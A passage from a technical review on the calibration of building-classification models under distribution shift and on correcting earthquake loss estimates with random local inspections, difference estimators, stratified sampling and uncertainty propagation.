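Lehmann and colleagues studied these questions in satellite and aerial images in August 2026. They had searched 152 papers on models pretrained on such images and found none that reported a measure of calibration.

The researchers took 16 encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear output layer on top of it for each of four image collections, which had 10 to 45 scene classes. They then simulated cloud and its shadow, sensor noise and motion blur in the test images, at five levels of severity. The heaviest cloud covered the whole image.

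| Test images | Mean accuracy | ECE, satellite-trained encoders | ECE, photograph-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 3 points | 4 points |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 40 points | 24 points |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 56 points | 39 points |
| Noise, grade 5 | 8% | 74 points | 55 points |
| Blur, grade 5 | 47% | 33 points | 19 points |

Nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. The rank correlation between the encoders' calibration on clean images and under grade 3 cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order, so results on clean images gave almost no guidance about which encoder to choose.

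The researchers fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, since a user wouldn't have labelled cloudy ones in advance. Under grade 3 cloud, temperature scaling raised the mean ECE of the satellite-trained encoders from 40.0 to 40.3 points and that of the photograph-trained ones from 24.1 to 25.1. Calibration on clean images was already good, so the fitting had little to correct. The effect on individual encoders was partly luck. Scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE from 59 to about 52 points, but raised that of Swin-Tiny, the best calibrated under this cloud, from 9 to about 16.

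Averaged over the 15 pretrained encoders, ensembles of five output layers reduced the error under grade 3 cloud by about 2 points, from roughly 33. The effect varied, and for Prithvi the ensemble helped slightly at grade 3 but hurt slightly at grade 5. This is a weaker form of ensemble than the one Ovadia and colleagues tested, because all five output layers share one encoder. If that encoder gives a cloudy town the features of a desert, all five layers receive the same misleading features.

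The Gaussian-process layer was the only method that made a large difference. It roughly halved the error under heavy cloud while keeping similar accuracy, but it tripled the error on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. It was also harder to fit, and an earlier version gave unstable results. The trade-off makes sense only for a user who expects a severe shift.

### Withholding the least confident labels

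With abstention, the classifier's label is used only if its confidence is above a threshold, and a person classifies the remaining buildings. Leaving those buildings out of the exposure model would change its mix of types. The method assumes that wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones, both in the target city and where the classifier was trained. The confidence values can be far too high as long as their order is useful. With only two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so it doesn't improve abstention.

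Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when they left out the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

Part of this decline follows from the lower accuracy itself. If every wrong label had lower confidence than every correct one, discarding the least confident tenth would raise accuracy from 84% to 93% on clean images, but only from 15% to 17% under the heaviest cloud. The researchers therefore also measured how far the actual confidence ordering was from this perfect one across all possible thresholds, with 0 being perfect. The score rose from 0.04 on clean images to 0.20 under the heaviest cloud. A random ordering would score roughly 0.15 and 0.29 respectively. Confidence therefore still contained a little information about which labels were wrong, but far less than on clean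 images, and much too little to make a classifier with 15% accuracy usable.

### Encoders that barely react

The satellite-trained encoders were more overconfident because their features changed less under corruption (see the section on unfamiliar cases). Lehmann and colleagues measured this with a similarity score that equals 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. It averaged 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for photograph-trained ones. If the features hardly move, the output layer receives nearly the same input, so its confidence hardly drops. Images whose features moved more than the median but which were still misclassified with over 90% confidence made up 14% of the images for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for photograph-trained ones.

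The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, and training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred images, which alone could explain some of the difference. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features yet was the least overconfident by the last measure. A proper test of the explanation would require encoders that differ only in the images they are trained on.

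These experiments changed only the image quality. The scenes, the sensors and the meaning of each class stayed the same, so none of the experiments tested a classifier in another region. Lehmann and colleagues call this a near shift, and a change of region a far shift. A new city may well be easier in one respect, since sharp photographs of its buildings should not reduce accuracy to 15%. But it can also be harder, because plaster or brick may mean something different there, and no image corruption imitates that change. Lehmann and colleagues also cite EarthShift, a benchmark that holds out real regions, sensors and periods. Performance on it fell by about 15% to 20%, and pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage, but the benchmark did not measure calibration.

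### Reweighting the training city

Importance-weighted calibration tries to make the held-out cases from the training city resemble the target city. Each gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q is how common cases like x are in the target population and p is how common they are in the training population. The analyst then fits a temperature, or another correction, to the weighted cases.

Suppose 90% of the held-out buildings are terraces and 10% are towers, and the classifier gives every label 95% confidence. It is right for 96% of the terraces and 70% of the towers, or 93% overall, which is close to its stated confidence. In the target city, half the buildings are towers. To match that mix, each held-out terrace gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each tower 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracy is 83%, and the fitted temperature lowers the confidence to match, using no labels from the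 target city.

An analyst has to estimate the weights. The classifier described earlier, which tells the two cities' photographs apart, can provide them if it was trained on equal numbers of each. If it gives a training-city photograph an 80% probability of coming from the target city, that photograph gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the weighted calibration loss in the training population equals the loss in the target population. In one of the paper's illustrations, the result was close to what target labels would have given. The proof requires that the same appearance implies the same class in both populations. If the target city's towers are built differently and the classifier is right for only 40% of them, the photographs and weights don't change, so the corrected confidence is still 83%, but the accuracy is 68%.

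*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds the condition that no weight may be extremely large, so every common kind of target building must also occur reasonably often in the training city. Large weights are costly even when this holds, because a few buildings then determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

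For 1,000 held-out buildings in the example, this gives 360. If the two cities' cameras differ, the weights can become extreme even if the buildings are alike, so the analyst should correct the camera differences first.

### Thresholds from several populations

Developers can also use the test that leaves out one city at a time for calibration, by fitting a temperature or an abstention threshold on each held-out city and keeping the most cautious value. This protects the user if the target city is no more difficult than the worst held-out city. No published test of building classifiers appears to do this.

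The closest experiment concerns language models that choose from a list of options. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined several signs of uncertainty into a risk score and set abstention thresholds using the model's familiar tasks and two substitute shifts, science questions and emotion recognition. They wanted at most 10% errors among the answers the model kept, so a threshold passed only if the error rate on separate calibration cases was below that limit with 90% confidence. With 200 answered cases, for example, that allows at most 14 errors, or 7%.

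The researchers then tested tasks they had not used to set the thresholds. With the risk score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With the highest class probability as the score and the same certification, it exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests. Choosing the score carefully and setting a cautious threshold both seem worthwhile, but the researchers state that no guarantee is possible for shifts outside the calibration data.

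### Sets of classes instead of one label

Conformal prediction gives each building a set of possible classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual procedure uses n labelled calibration cases that the classifier did not train on. Each case gets a score for how badly the classifier did on it, such as one minus the probability it gave the true class. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, in ascending order, where α is the acceptable share of misses. The set for a new building contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

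With 99 calibration cases and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 4%. The brick house's class probabilities are 92%, 4.6%, 2.8% and 0.6%, so its set is "unreinforced masonry or confined masonry".

The guarantee assumes that the new building comes from the same population as the calibration cases. The building's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but the sets are larger.

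However, the guarantee holds only on average across buildings. The sets could include the right class for every ordinary house and miss it for every building of a rare, weak type that makes up 10% of the city. No set can contain a class that is missing from the classifier's list. The sets also do not give the number of buildings in each class. If 3,000 of the 10,000 buildings in the loss example have both masonry and concrete in their sets, the mean loss ratio can vary by 0.06 depending on which class is right for them, a third of the true value of 0.18.

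More importantly, calibration cases from the training city don't support the guarantee in another one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore it under input shift. Their method gives each calibration score a share of the total weight, and assigns the new case's share to an infinitely bad score:

shareᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x_new))

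The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the weight lies. Suppose all 99 calibration buildings have a weight of 1 and the new building has a weight of 12. The new building's share of the total weight is 12/111, or about 11%. This is more than 10%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every class on the list. An analyst would want this result for a kind of building that is rare in the training city.

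The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, predicting a range of values instead of a set of classes. They wanted 90% of the ranges to contain the true value, a rate called coverage, and averaged the results over 5,000 random divisions of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but results varied more between divisions because the effective sample was smaller. The test used the true weights, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift.

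*KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly the overlap condition for weighting, which is that every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing among the calibration cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses the coverage an analyst gets from a single calibration set, rather than the average over all possible sets. In its example, a small group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. A guarantee based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as if it were about 21 times smaller. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that weighting also works for class-mix shift if the weights are the ratios of the class proportions. To calculate them, the analyst needs to know the target city's class mix.

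None of these weights can correct for meaning shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also notes that any correction made without target labels depends on an assumption about how the two populations are related.

### Auditing the classifier with local labels

If the calibration cases are a random sample from the target city, the coverage guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction holds there however large the shift, apart from the problem of unseen classes. The prediction sets may still omit the true class too often for the buildings that are hardest to classify.

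Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the local labels to find cases the classifier is likely to get wrong. They split the labelled local sample in two. On one part, they record whether each of the classifier's labels is right and train a small "audit" model to predict this from the case itself, the classifier's confidence and, if available, the case's distance from the training data. They use the other part to set the conformal threshold.

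With two classes, the audit model's estimate that a label is correct also gives the probability of the other class. If the classifier labels a plastered house as concrete and the audit model estimates a 30% chance that the label is right, the probability that the house is masonry is 70%. Unlike temperature scaling, the audit model can therefore reverse a label, and it can learn from local examples that plaster is misleading.

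The method guarantees 90% coverage on average over the target population even if the audit model is poor. A variant also gives a guarantee for groups of cases by how reliable the classifier really is on them:

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases the audit model puts in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the group)

If a fifth of the buildings are unreliable and the audit model misplaces 2% of all buildings, coverage among the unreliable ones is at least 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.2, or 79%.

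Zhou and colleagues tested this on a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital. In the main test, 90% of the target images came from that hospital and 10% from another, and the researchers used between 200 and 2,000 labelled target images. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction, with or without a form of temperature scaling, fell short on the images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered these images better and were about as small on average. Retraining the classifier on the same few labels gave needlessly large sets.

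This is the most relevant result here for someone with a few hundred inspected buildings, because it involves a real change of place. But most of the target images came from the training hospital, which makes the task easier than a complete move to a new city. The method also needs enough labels for both parts of the sample, and the researchers say its main weakness is very small samples.

### The methods side by side

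None of the tests in the table moved a building classifier to a new region.

| Method | Data needed | Shift tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-out labels from the training population | Simulated cloud on satellite and aerial images | Error unchanged under grade 3 cloud (40.0 to 40.3 points for satellite-trained encoders); class totals cannot change |
| Deep ensemble | Training data and several training runs | Distorted photographs; simulated cloud | Best method on photographs; small and uneven gains under cloud with a shared encoder |
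| Gaussian-process output layer | Training data | Simulated cloud | Error roughly halved under heavy cloud, tripled on clean images |
| Abstention by confidence | People to classify the withheld cases | Simulated cloud, noise and blur | Leaving out the least confident 10% stopped helping |
| Importance-weighted calibration | Training-population labels and unlabelled target cases | Input shift, in an illustration | Close to calibration with target labels |
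| Abstention thresholds from several populations | Labels from each population | New tasks for language models | More than 10% errors in 3 to 5 of 27 tests |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Calibration labels and accurate weights | Resampled wing-noise data | Coverage of 90.8%, against 82.2% without weights |
| Audited conformal prediction | A few hundred or more target labels | 10% of images from another hospital | 90% coverage overall, with better coverage of unreliable cases |

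## Labelling a local sample and correcting the totals

An analyst can correct a loss estimate by inspecting a few hundred buildings in the target city, even without knowing why the classifier fails there. The analyst uses the inspections to estimate the average error in the classifier's labels, then adjusts the total accordingly. This works under all four kinds of shift, including meaning shift, but it requires a random sample from the target city and reliable labels for the sampled buildings.

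### Drawing the sample

The analyst uses a computer to pick buildings at random from the list of all those the classifier labelled, and engineers inspect only the sampled buildings. If the engineers chose buildings on main roads because they are easier to reach, the sample might be newer than the rest of the buildings. If they replace a house behind a locked gate with the one next door, houses behind locked gates drop out of the results.

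The sample must include buildings that the classifier labelled with high confidence, because in the running example they account for 1,200 of the 1,600 missed masonry buildings. Engineers should record their own answer before they see the classifier's, since it could sway them. They also need a way to record materials that are not on the classifier's list. In a random sample of 400, a type that makes up 10% of the city's buildings will appear about 40 times. A type that makes up 0.5% will appear about twice, and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all.

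In the example, 40% of the 10,000 buildings are masonry, but the classifier labels only 27% as masonry. A random sample of 400 would give these results on average.

| Classifier's label | Masonry on inspection | Concrete on inspection | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry | 96 | 12 | 108 |
| Concrete | 64 | 228 | 292 |
| All | 160 | 240 | 400 |

### Correcting the class shares

The columns of this table give the local confusion matrix. The classifier found 96 of the 160 masonry buildings, or 60%, and mislabelled 12 of the 240 concrete ones, or 5%. If p is the true share of masonry in the city, the predicted share should be

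0.27 = 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.22/0.55 = 40%, which gives the correct mean loss ratio of 0.18. With more than two classes, the analyst solves one such equation per class by inverting the confusion matrix:

p = (Cᵀ)⁻¹ q

Here q lists the predicted shares, and Cᵀ is the confusion matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

The rows of the table give a second estimate of the city's masonry share. Of the 108 buildings labelled masonry, 96 (89%) are actually masonry, as are 64 (22%) of the 292 labelled concrete. Applying these rates to the citywide labels, which are 27% masonry and 73% concrete, gives a masonry share of 0.27 × 0.89 + 0.73 × 0.22 = 40%. Map-makers call this the post-stratified estimator.

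The two routes agree here because the invented sample matches the city exactly. A real sample will not, and the second route will then be more precise. Its standard error on the mean loss ratio, which measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth by chance, is 0.0039, compared with 0.0064 for the first route. The first route, inversion, uses the sample only to estimate the two error rates and makes no use of the finding that 160 of the 400 inspected buildings were masonry. It then divides by the difference between 60% and 5%, which magnifies any error. If the classifier found only 30% of the masonry, the divisor would be 0.25, and an error of one percentage point in the predicted share would become four points in the corrected share.

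Inversion is still useful when the inspected buildings don't reflect the city's mix. An analyst might have 200 masonry buildings from one archive and 200 concrete ones from another. If each group is typical of its class, the columns of the table are still right, but the rows are not.

### Borrowing the training city's matrix

It is tempting to skip the inspections and use the confusion matrix that the developers measured in the training city. In the earlier plaster example, that city also had 40% masonry, and the classifier found 90% of it there and 95% of the concrete. The equation becomes

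0.27 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)

Now p is 26%, and the estimated mean loss ratio is 0.152. The uncorrected estimate was 0.154, so the correction moved it further from the true value of 0.18.

The classifier labelled 39% of the training city as masonry and 27% of the target city. The true share is the same in both, but plaster hides more of the masonry walls in the target city, so the classifier misses more of it. The calculation assumes that the classifier recognises masonry equally well in both cities, so it wrongly attributes the whole drop to a smaller share of masonry.

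Label-shift estimators assume that each class looks the same in the training and target populations. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia detector trained in a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it classifies 5% of patients as having it. Their method estimates the real rate by combining the confusion matrix from the training population with the predicted shares in the new one. They prove that the estimate converges to the real rate as the data grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The proof also requires that the matrix can be inverted and that the training data contain every class in the target population. As they acknowledge, epidemiologists used an earlier form of the estimator in the 1960s.

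The method can work well when little besides the class mix has changed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, used a version of it to count plankton in 329,832 images that an underwater instrument took in 2014. They took the confusion matrix from labelled images from the previous year. The main change between the years was how common plankton were relative to other particles, and the resulting interval contained the hand count. But the images came from the same observatory one year apart, a much smaller change than moving from one city to another.

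An analyst can seldom tell from the predicted shares that the borrowed matrix is wrong. In the building example, any predicted share between 5% and 90% gives a possible value of p, so the analyst gets a warning only outside that range. A small local sample is a far better test. Fifty random inspections would include about 20 masonry buildings. The classifier would find about 12 of them, but it would be expected to find 18 if the training city's matrix applied. In that case, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

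### Adding back the average error

A loss estimate doesn't need corrected class shares at all. The analyst can correct the loss itself:

corrected mean loss = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

ŷᵢ is the loss ratio that goes with the classifier's label for building i, and yᵢ is the one that goes with the engineer's label. The first sum runs over all N buildings in the city and the second over the n inspected ones. In the sample of 400, the difference is +0.20 for the 64 missed masonry buildings, −0.20 for the 12 concrete buildings labelled masonry, and zero for the rest. The average is 0.026, and 0.154 + 0.026 = 0.18.

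Is this better than ignoring the classifier and averaging the 400 inspected buildings? For the sample alone, the variance of the loss ratio between buildings is

0.4 × 0.30² + 0.6 × 0.10² − 0.18² = 0.0096

The standard deviation is the square root, 0.098. Dividing by √400 = 20 gives a standard error of 0.0049.

For the corrected estimate, the first sum covers every building and so has no sampling error. Only the average difference varies from sample to sample. The difference is 0.20 in size for 19% of buildings, so its variance is

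0.19 × 0.20² − 0.026² = 0.0069

The standard deviation is 0.083 and the standard error is 0.0042. Without the classifier, the engineers would have to inspect about 555 buildings to get the same standard error. The classifier therefore saves about 155 inspections, a modest gain for a classifier that is right 81% of the time.

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s and call it the difference estimator. They justify it by design-based estimation, which treats the city's buildings as fixed and only the choice of which to inspect as random. The sampling procedure guarantees that the estimate is right on average, however bad the classifier is. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states the condition that the prediction method must not depend on the sample. An analyst who also wants to retrain the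 classifier on the inspected buildings has to split the sample, so that no building's error comes from a model trained on that building.

Angelopoulos and colleagues called the approach prediction-powered inference and extended it to medians and regression coefficients, among other quantities. For an average, they acknowledge that their formula is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that a later, tuned version also has a counterpart in survey statistics:

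tuned estimate = sample mean of y + λ × (city mean of ŷ − sample mean of ŷ)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it does not use the classifier. The best λ is the covariance of y and ŷ divided by the variance of ŷ. In the example it is 0.67, and the standard error falls to 0.0039, the same as for the post-stratified estimator.

Tuning λ matters more when the classifier is poor. One that recognised 60% of the masonry and only 70% of the concrete would give a standard error of 0.0058 with λ = 1, so the analyst would do better to use the labelled sample alone. With the best λ, the standard error would be 0.0047, slightly lower than the sample alone gives.

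| Method, with 400 random inspections | Bias in mean loss ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.026 | 0 |
| Inverting the training city's matrix | −0.028 | Near 0 with many training labels |
| Inverting the local matrix | About 0 | 0.0064 |
| Inspected buildings alone | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Adding back the average error | 0 | 0.0042 |
| Post-stratified or tuned estimate | About 0 | 0.0039 |

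The first two rows look the most precise and are the furthest from the truth.

Correcting the loss instead of the class shares also lets the analyst account for each inspected building's soil and replacement cost. The analyst can run the loss model twice for each of these buildings, once with each label, and average the difference between the two results. In the earlier example where the classifier missed more masonry on soft soil, the average difference rises from 0.026 to 0.031 and corrects the whole bias. The method also works for an unseen class if a vulnerability function for it exists. It needs only one average, whereas a confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 cells, most of which would hold few or none of the 400 inspected buildings.

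### Tests on maps of crops and forests

Land-cover maps pose the same problem as building inventories, since a classifier labels millions of pixels and the user wants a total area. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,596 parcels of the Amazon that already had deforestation labels. They repeatedly hid most of the labels and tried to estimate the deforested share. Treating the satellite predictions as true gave a narrow interval that missed the true share. To show that any deforestation had occurred, they needed 21 labels when they also used the predictions and 35 when they used labels alone.

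Lu, Bates and Wang (2024) compared several corrections in *Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*. They first treated a crop map of Iowa, with 35% of the area under maize, as the truth and added errors to copies of it in controlled ways. One copy was still 86% accurate but put the maize share at 21%. The corrected estimates stayed centred on 35%. With 100 labels, using a copy in which 10% of the points had random labels raised the effective sample size to 578, while using a copy that was pure noise did not raise it at all.

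They then used 1,386 real labels to estimate the share of the Brazilian Amazon that people had cleared between 2000 and 2015. Prediction-powered inference gave an estimate as precise as 1.8 times as many labels would give on their own. For the post-stratified estimator, the factor was 1.9. Using a second map to help choose the label locations raised it to about 2.4. In the building example, the post-stratified factor was 1.6.

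Unlike in the earlier Amazon test, the deforested area estimated from the map alone fell within the corrected intervals. Lu and colleagues point out that nobody could have known this without the labels. But the map was misleading about how deforestation varies with the steepness of the land. It showed almost no relation between the two, whereas every method that used the labels found less deforestation on steep slopes.

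None of these tests applied a classifier in a new region. This matters less here than for the methods in earlier sections, because the correction uses errors measured in the local sample and assumes nothing about where the classifier was trained.

### Where to send the engineers

The analyst can often improve on a simple random sample by dividing the city's buildings into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The classifier's output provides natural strata. The table divides the 10,000 buildings by label and confidence, with group sizes invented to fit the earlier example.

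| Label and confidence | Buildings | Actually masonry | Inspections in proportion to size | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry, high | 2,000 | 97% | 80 | 37 |
| Masonry, low | 700 | 66% | 28 | 36 |
| Concrete, low | 1,300 | 31% | 52 | 65 |
| Concrete, high | 6,000 | 20% | 240 | 262 |

The last column follows a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 and that Mozer recommends for this purpose. The number of inspections in a stratum should be proportional to

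Nₖ × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ))

Nₖ is the number of buildings in stratum k, and sₖ is the share of them that are masonry. The square root is largest when half the buildings in the stratum are masonry, because the label is then least informative about the material.

Nearly two-thirds of the inspections go to buildings that the classifier confidently called concrete, because there are so many of them that they dominate the total. Engineers looking for individual errors would do better to inspect the low-confidence buildings. If all 400 inspections went to those 2,000 buildings, the average error there would be 0.016. Applying that to the whole city would give a mean loss ratio of 0.170, which is still 6% too low.

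The shares in the third column are unknown before the inspections begin. The analyst can allocate the first 100 inspections in proportion to size, estimate the shares from the results, and use those estimates to allocate the rest. The best allocation lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.0038 with proportional allocation to 0.0037.

A more common and more serious mistake is to inspect the same number of buildings from each predicted class, which developers often do when they want to report accuracy for each class. With 200 from each, the standard error of the mean loss ratio is 0.0044, compared with 0.0039 for a proportional split. *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) makes the same point about maps of land-cover change, where a sample that measures the accuracy of the "change" label well may give a poor estimate of the changed area.

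When strata have different sampling rates, each inspected building must count for the number of buildings it represents. Under the best allocation, a confident masonry label stands for about 54 buildings and a doubtful one for about 19. The corrected total is then

total = Σ ŷᵢ + Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

where wᵢ is the number of buildings that building i represents. Leaving out the weights can do great harm. With 100 inspections in each of the four strata, the raw share of masonry would be 53%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a weighted version of the same correction for opinion surveys.

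Real buildings also differ in value. In the Valparaíso data that Gómez Zapata and colleagues used, a reinforced concrete building of 8 to 19 storeys costs about $4 million to replace, 77 times as much as a low unreinforced masonry building, so one wrong label on a tower can affect the total more than dozens of wrong labels on houses. Towers should form their own stratum, and if there are only a few, the engineers should inspect them all.

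The number of inspections depends on the margin of error m that the user can accept. For a 95% interval,

n = (1.96 × σ / m)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors that remain after the correction. For a margin of 5% of the true loss, m is 0.009. The post-stratified estimator, with a σ of 0.078, needs about 290 inspections, while inspections without a classifier need about 455. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the city hardly matters, so a city of a million similar buildings needs about the same number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for such planning.

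Even a small sample is worth having when the bias is large. With 50 random inspections, adding back the average error removes a bias of 0.026, and this correction has a standard error of 0.012, less than half the bias.

### Districts and streets

A single correction for the whole city can leave every district's estimate wrong. Suppose the classifier's loss estimate is too low by 0.046 in the old town and by 0.006 in the new town, and each contains half the buildings. Adding the average error of 0.026 to both estimates makes the city's total right. But the old town's estimate is still 0.020 too low and the new town's is now 0.020 too high, so the estimated difference between them is off by 0.040.

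Mozer derives this result for experiments in which a language model scores the essays of a treated and an untreated group. If the model's average error differs between the groups, a shared correction leaves that difference in the estimated effect, and more labels do not reduce it. Correcting each group separately removes it. In the city, 200 inspections per district would give each district's loss a standard error of about 0.006, if the errors vary as much within each district as across the whole city.

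Errors also cluster within districts, since one builder may have put up a whole street. A random sample handles this without bias. To save travel, though, an analyst may prefer to pick 40 streets at random and inspect ten buildings on each. A common approximation for the resulting increase in variance is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is now the number of buildings per street and ρ the correlation between errors on the same street. With ten buildings and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so the 400 inspections are worth only about 143 independent ones. Software that assumes independent labels will then report intervals that are too narrow. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) examines the related problem of estimating regression coefficients from maps whose errors depend on location.

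### When the experts are wrong

The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the engineers record. If they work from photographs and recognise 80% of the masonry buildings and 98% of the concrete ones, they will record 33% of the buildings as masonry. The corrected mean loss ratio is then 0.166, or 8% too low, and its 95% interval excludes the true value of 0.18. More labels of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

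A general-purpose AI model could also do the labelling, but its labels may differ from those of local experts. In *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning*, Shabrina, Asa and colleagues (2026) had three models identify the construction, use and number of storeys of buildings in street photographs from Penjaringan, a poor coastal district of Jakarta. They compared the answers with those of civil engineers and architects who knew Indonesian buildings. On 6,000 images, overall agreement was between 70% and 72%. It was about 80% for storeys, 70% for construction and 63% for use. In an earlier round with 2,000 images, agreement on construction under one prompt wording was 57% for one model and 77% for another.

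The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and current ones may well do better. A more lasting problem is that the experts also judged from images, so they and the models may both be wrong about what is behind a façade. AI labels can still serve as the predictions ŷ in the formula, but they should not replace the inspected labels y until someone has checked them against the buildings themselves.

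Trained experts also disagree, and the pattern of disagreement can vary by city. *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (Hechinger, Zhu and Kauermann, 2023) analysed the votes of 11 experts on 159,581 satellite image patches from nine European cities. The experts assigned each patch to one of 17 types of land surface, such as dense low buildings or scattered trees. They all agreed on 77% of the patches. Most of the confusion was between types of built-up area, and some experts voted differently from the rest despite having had the same training.

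Nobody knew the true class of the patches, so Hechinger and colleagues used a statistical model to infer the most plausible classes from the pattern of votes. This gave a confusion matrix for the experts in each city. The matrices differed significantly for 11 of the 36 pairs of cities, when about two would be expected by chance. Berlin differed from London but not from Munich. The researchers acknowledge that part of this could come from the way the project selected patches in each city. Even so, an analyst should not assume that a survey team's error rate in one city will hold in another.

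This is a routine step in guidance on land-cover maps. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) recommends evaluating the variability and possible errors in the reference labels. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) provides a current international protocol.

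A second engineer can relabel a random fifth of the buildings in the sample, as in fish ageing, but finding the cases where both engineers are wrong requires a more thorough inspection, using drawings or opening a wall. The analyst can then apply the difference estimator again, adding the average difference between the labels from the thorough inspection and the engineers' first labels. If the engineers labelled 400 buildings from photographs and then thoroughly inspected a random 80 of them, the 8% bias would disappear, but the standard error would rise to somewhat above 0.007. Labelling more buildings from photographs would hardly reduce the standard error, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 80 thorough inspections.

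### Carrying the uncertainty into the loss model

A corrected average with a standard error is enough for a single earthquake. A full risk model simulates thousands of earthquakes and needs a class for every building, so the analyst has to turn the uncertainty about classes into a set of possible inventories.

Drawing each building's class independently, as described earlier, gives too narrow a range even with the rates from the sample. Those rates give every building labelled masonry an 89% chance of being masonry, and every building labelled concrete a 22% chance. The results average 0.18, as they should, but their standard deviation is 0.0008, about a fifth of the correct figure of about 0.0039.

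The draws treat the 22% as exact, but it comes from 292 inspected buildings, and the true rate could easily be 19% or 25%. Any error in the rate applies to all 7,300 buildings labelled concrete, so it doesn't average out. Independent draws include only the random variation between individual buildings, which makes the range too narrow by a factor of √(N/n). Here that is √(10,000/400) = 5. In a city of a million buildings with the same sample size, it would be 50.

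To include the shared error, the analyst draws the rates first. With two classes, a beta distribution describes which rates are plausible given the counts. Using the 64 masonry and 228 concrete buildings found among the concrete labels, and starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, the distribution is

rate ~ Beta(64 + 1, 228 + 1)

The rate for the masonry labels follows Beta(96 + 1, 12 + 1). With more than two classes, each predicted class has a Dirichlet distribution instead, and drawing once from each gives a full confusion matrix, normalised by predicted class.

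One draw might put the share of masonry at 91% among buildings labelled masonry and 20% among those labelled concrete. The analyst then randomly assigns masonry to those shares of each group, 39% of the city in total, and runs the loss model, which gives a mean loss ratio of 0.178. The next draw might give 87% and 25%, and a ratio of 0.183. After a thousand draws, about 95% of the ratios lie between 0.172 and 0.188. If each building is worth $50,000, that range is a repair bill of $86 million to $94 million.

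The difference matters most when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the engineers find only 52 masonry buildings, instead of 64, among the 292 buildings labelled concrete. The corrected mean loss ratio is then 0.174. Independent draws would give a range of about 0.173 to 0.175, which excludes the true value, while drawing the rates first gives a range of about 0.167 to 0.181, which includes it.

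Each inventory should stay the same through all the earthquakes in one simulated history. If the analyst draws a new confusion matrix for every earthquake, the errors average out over thousands of events, and the range around the average annual loss becomes too narrow again. When the corrections differ between districts, the analyst should draw separate rates for each, so that the simulation puts the additional masonry in the districts where the engineers found it.

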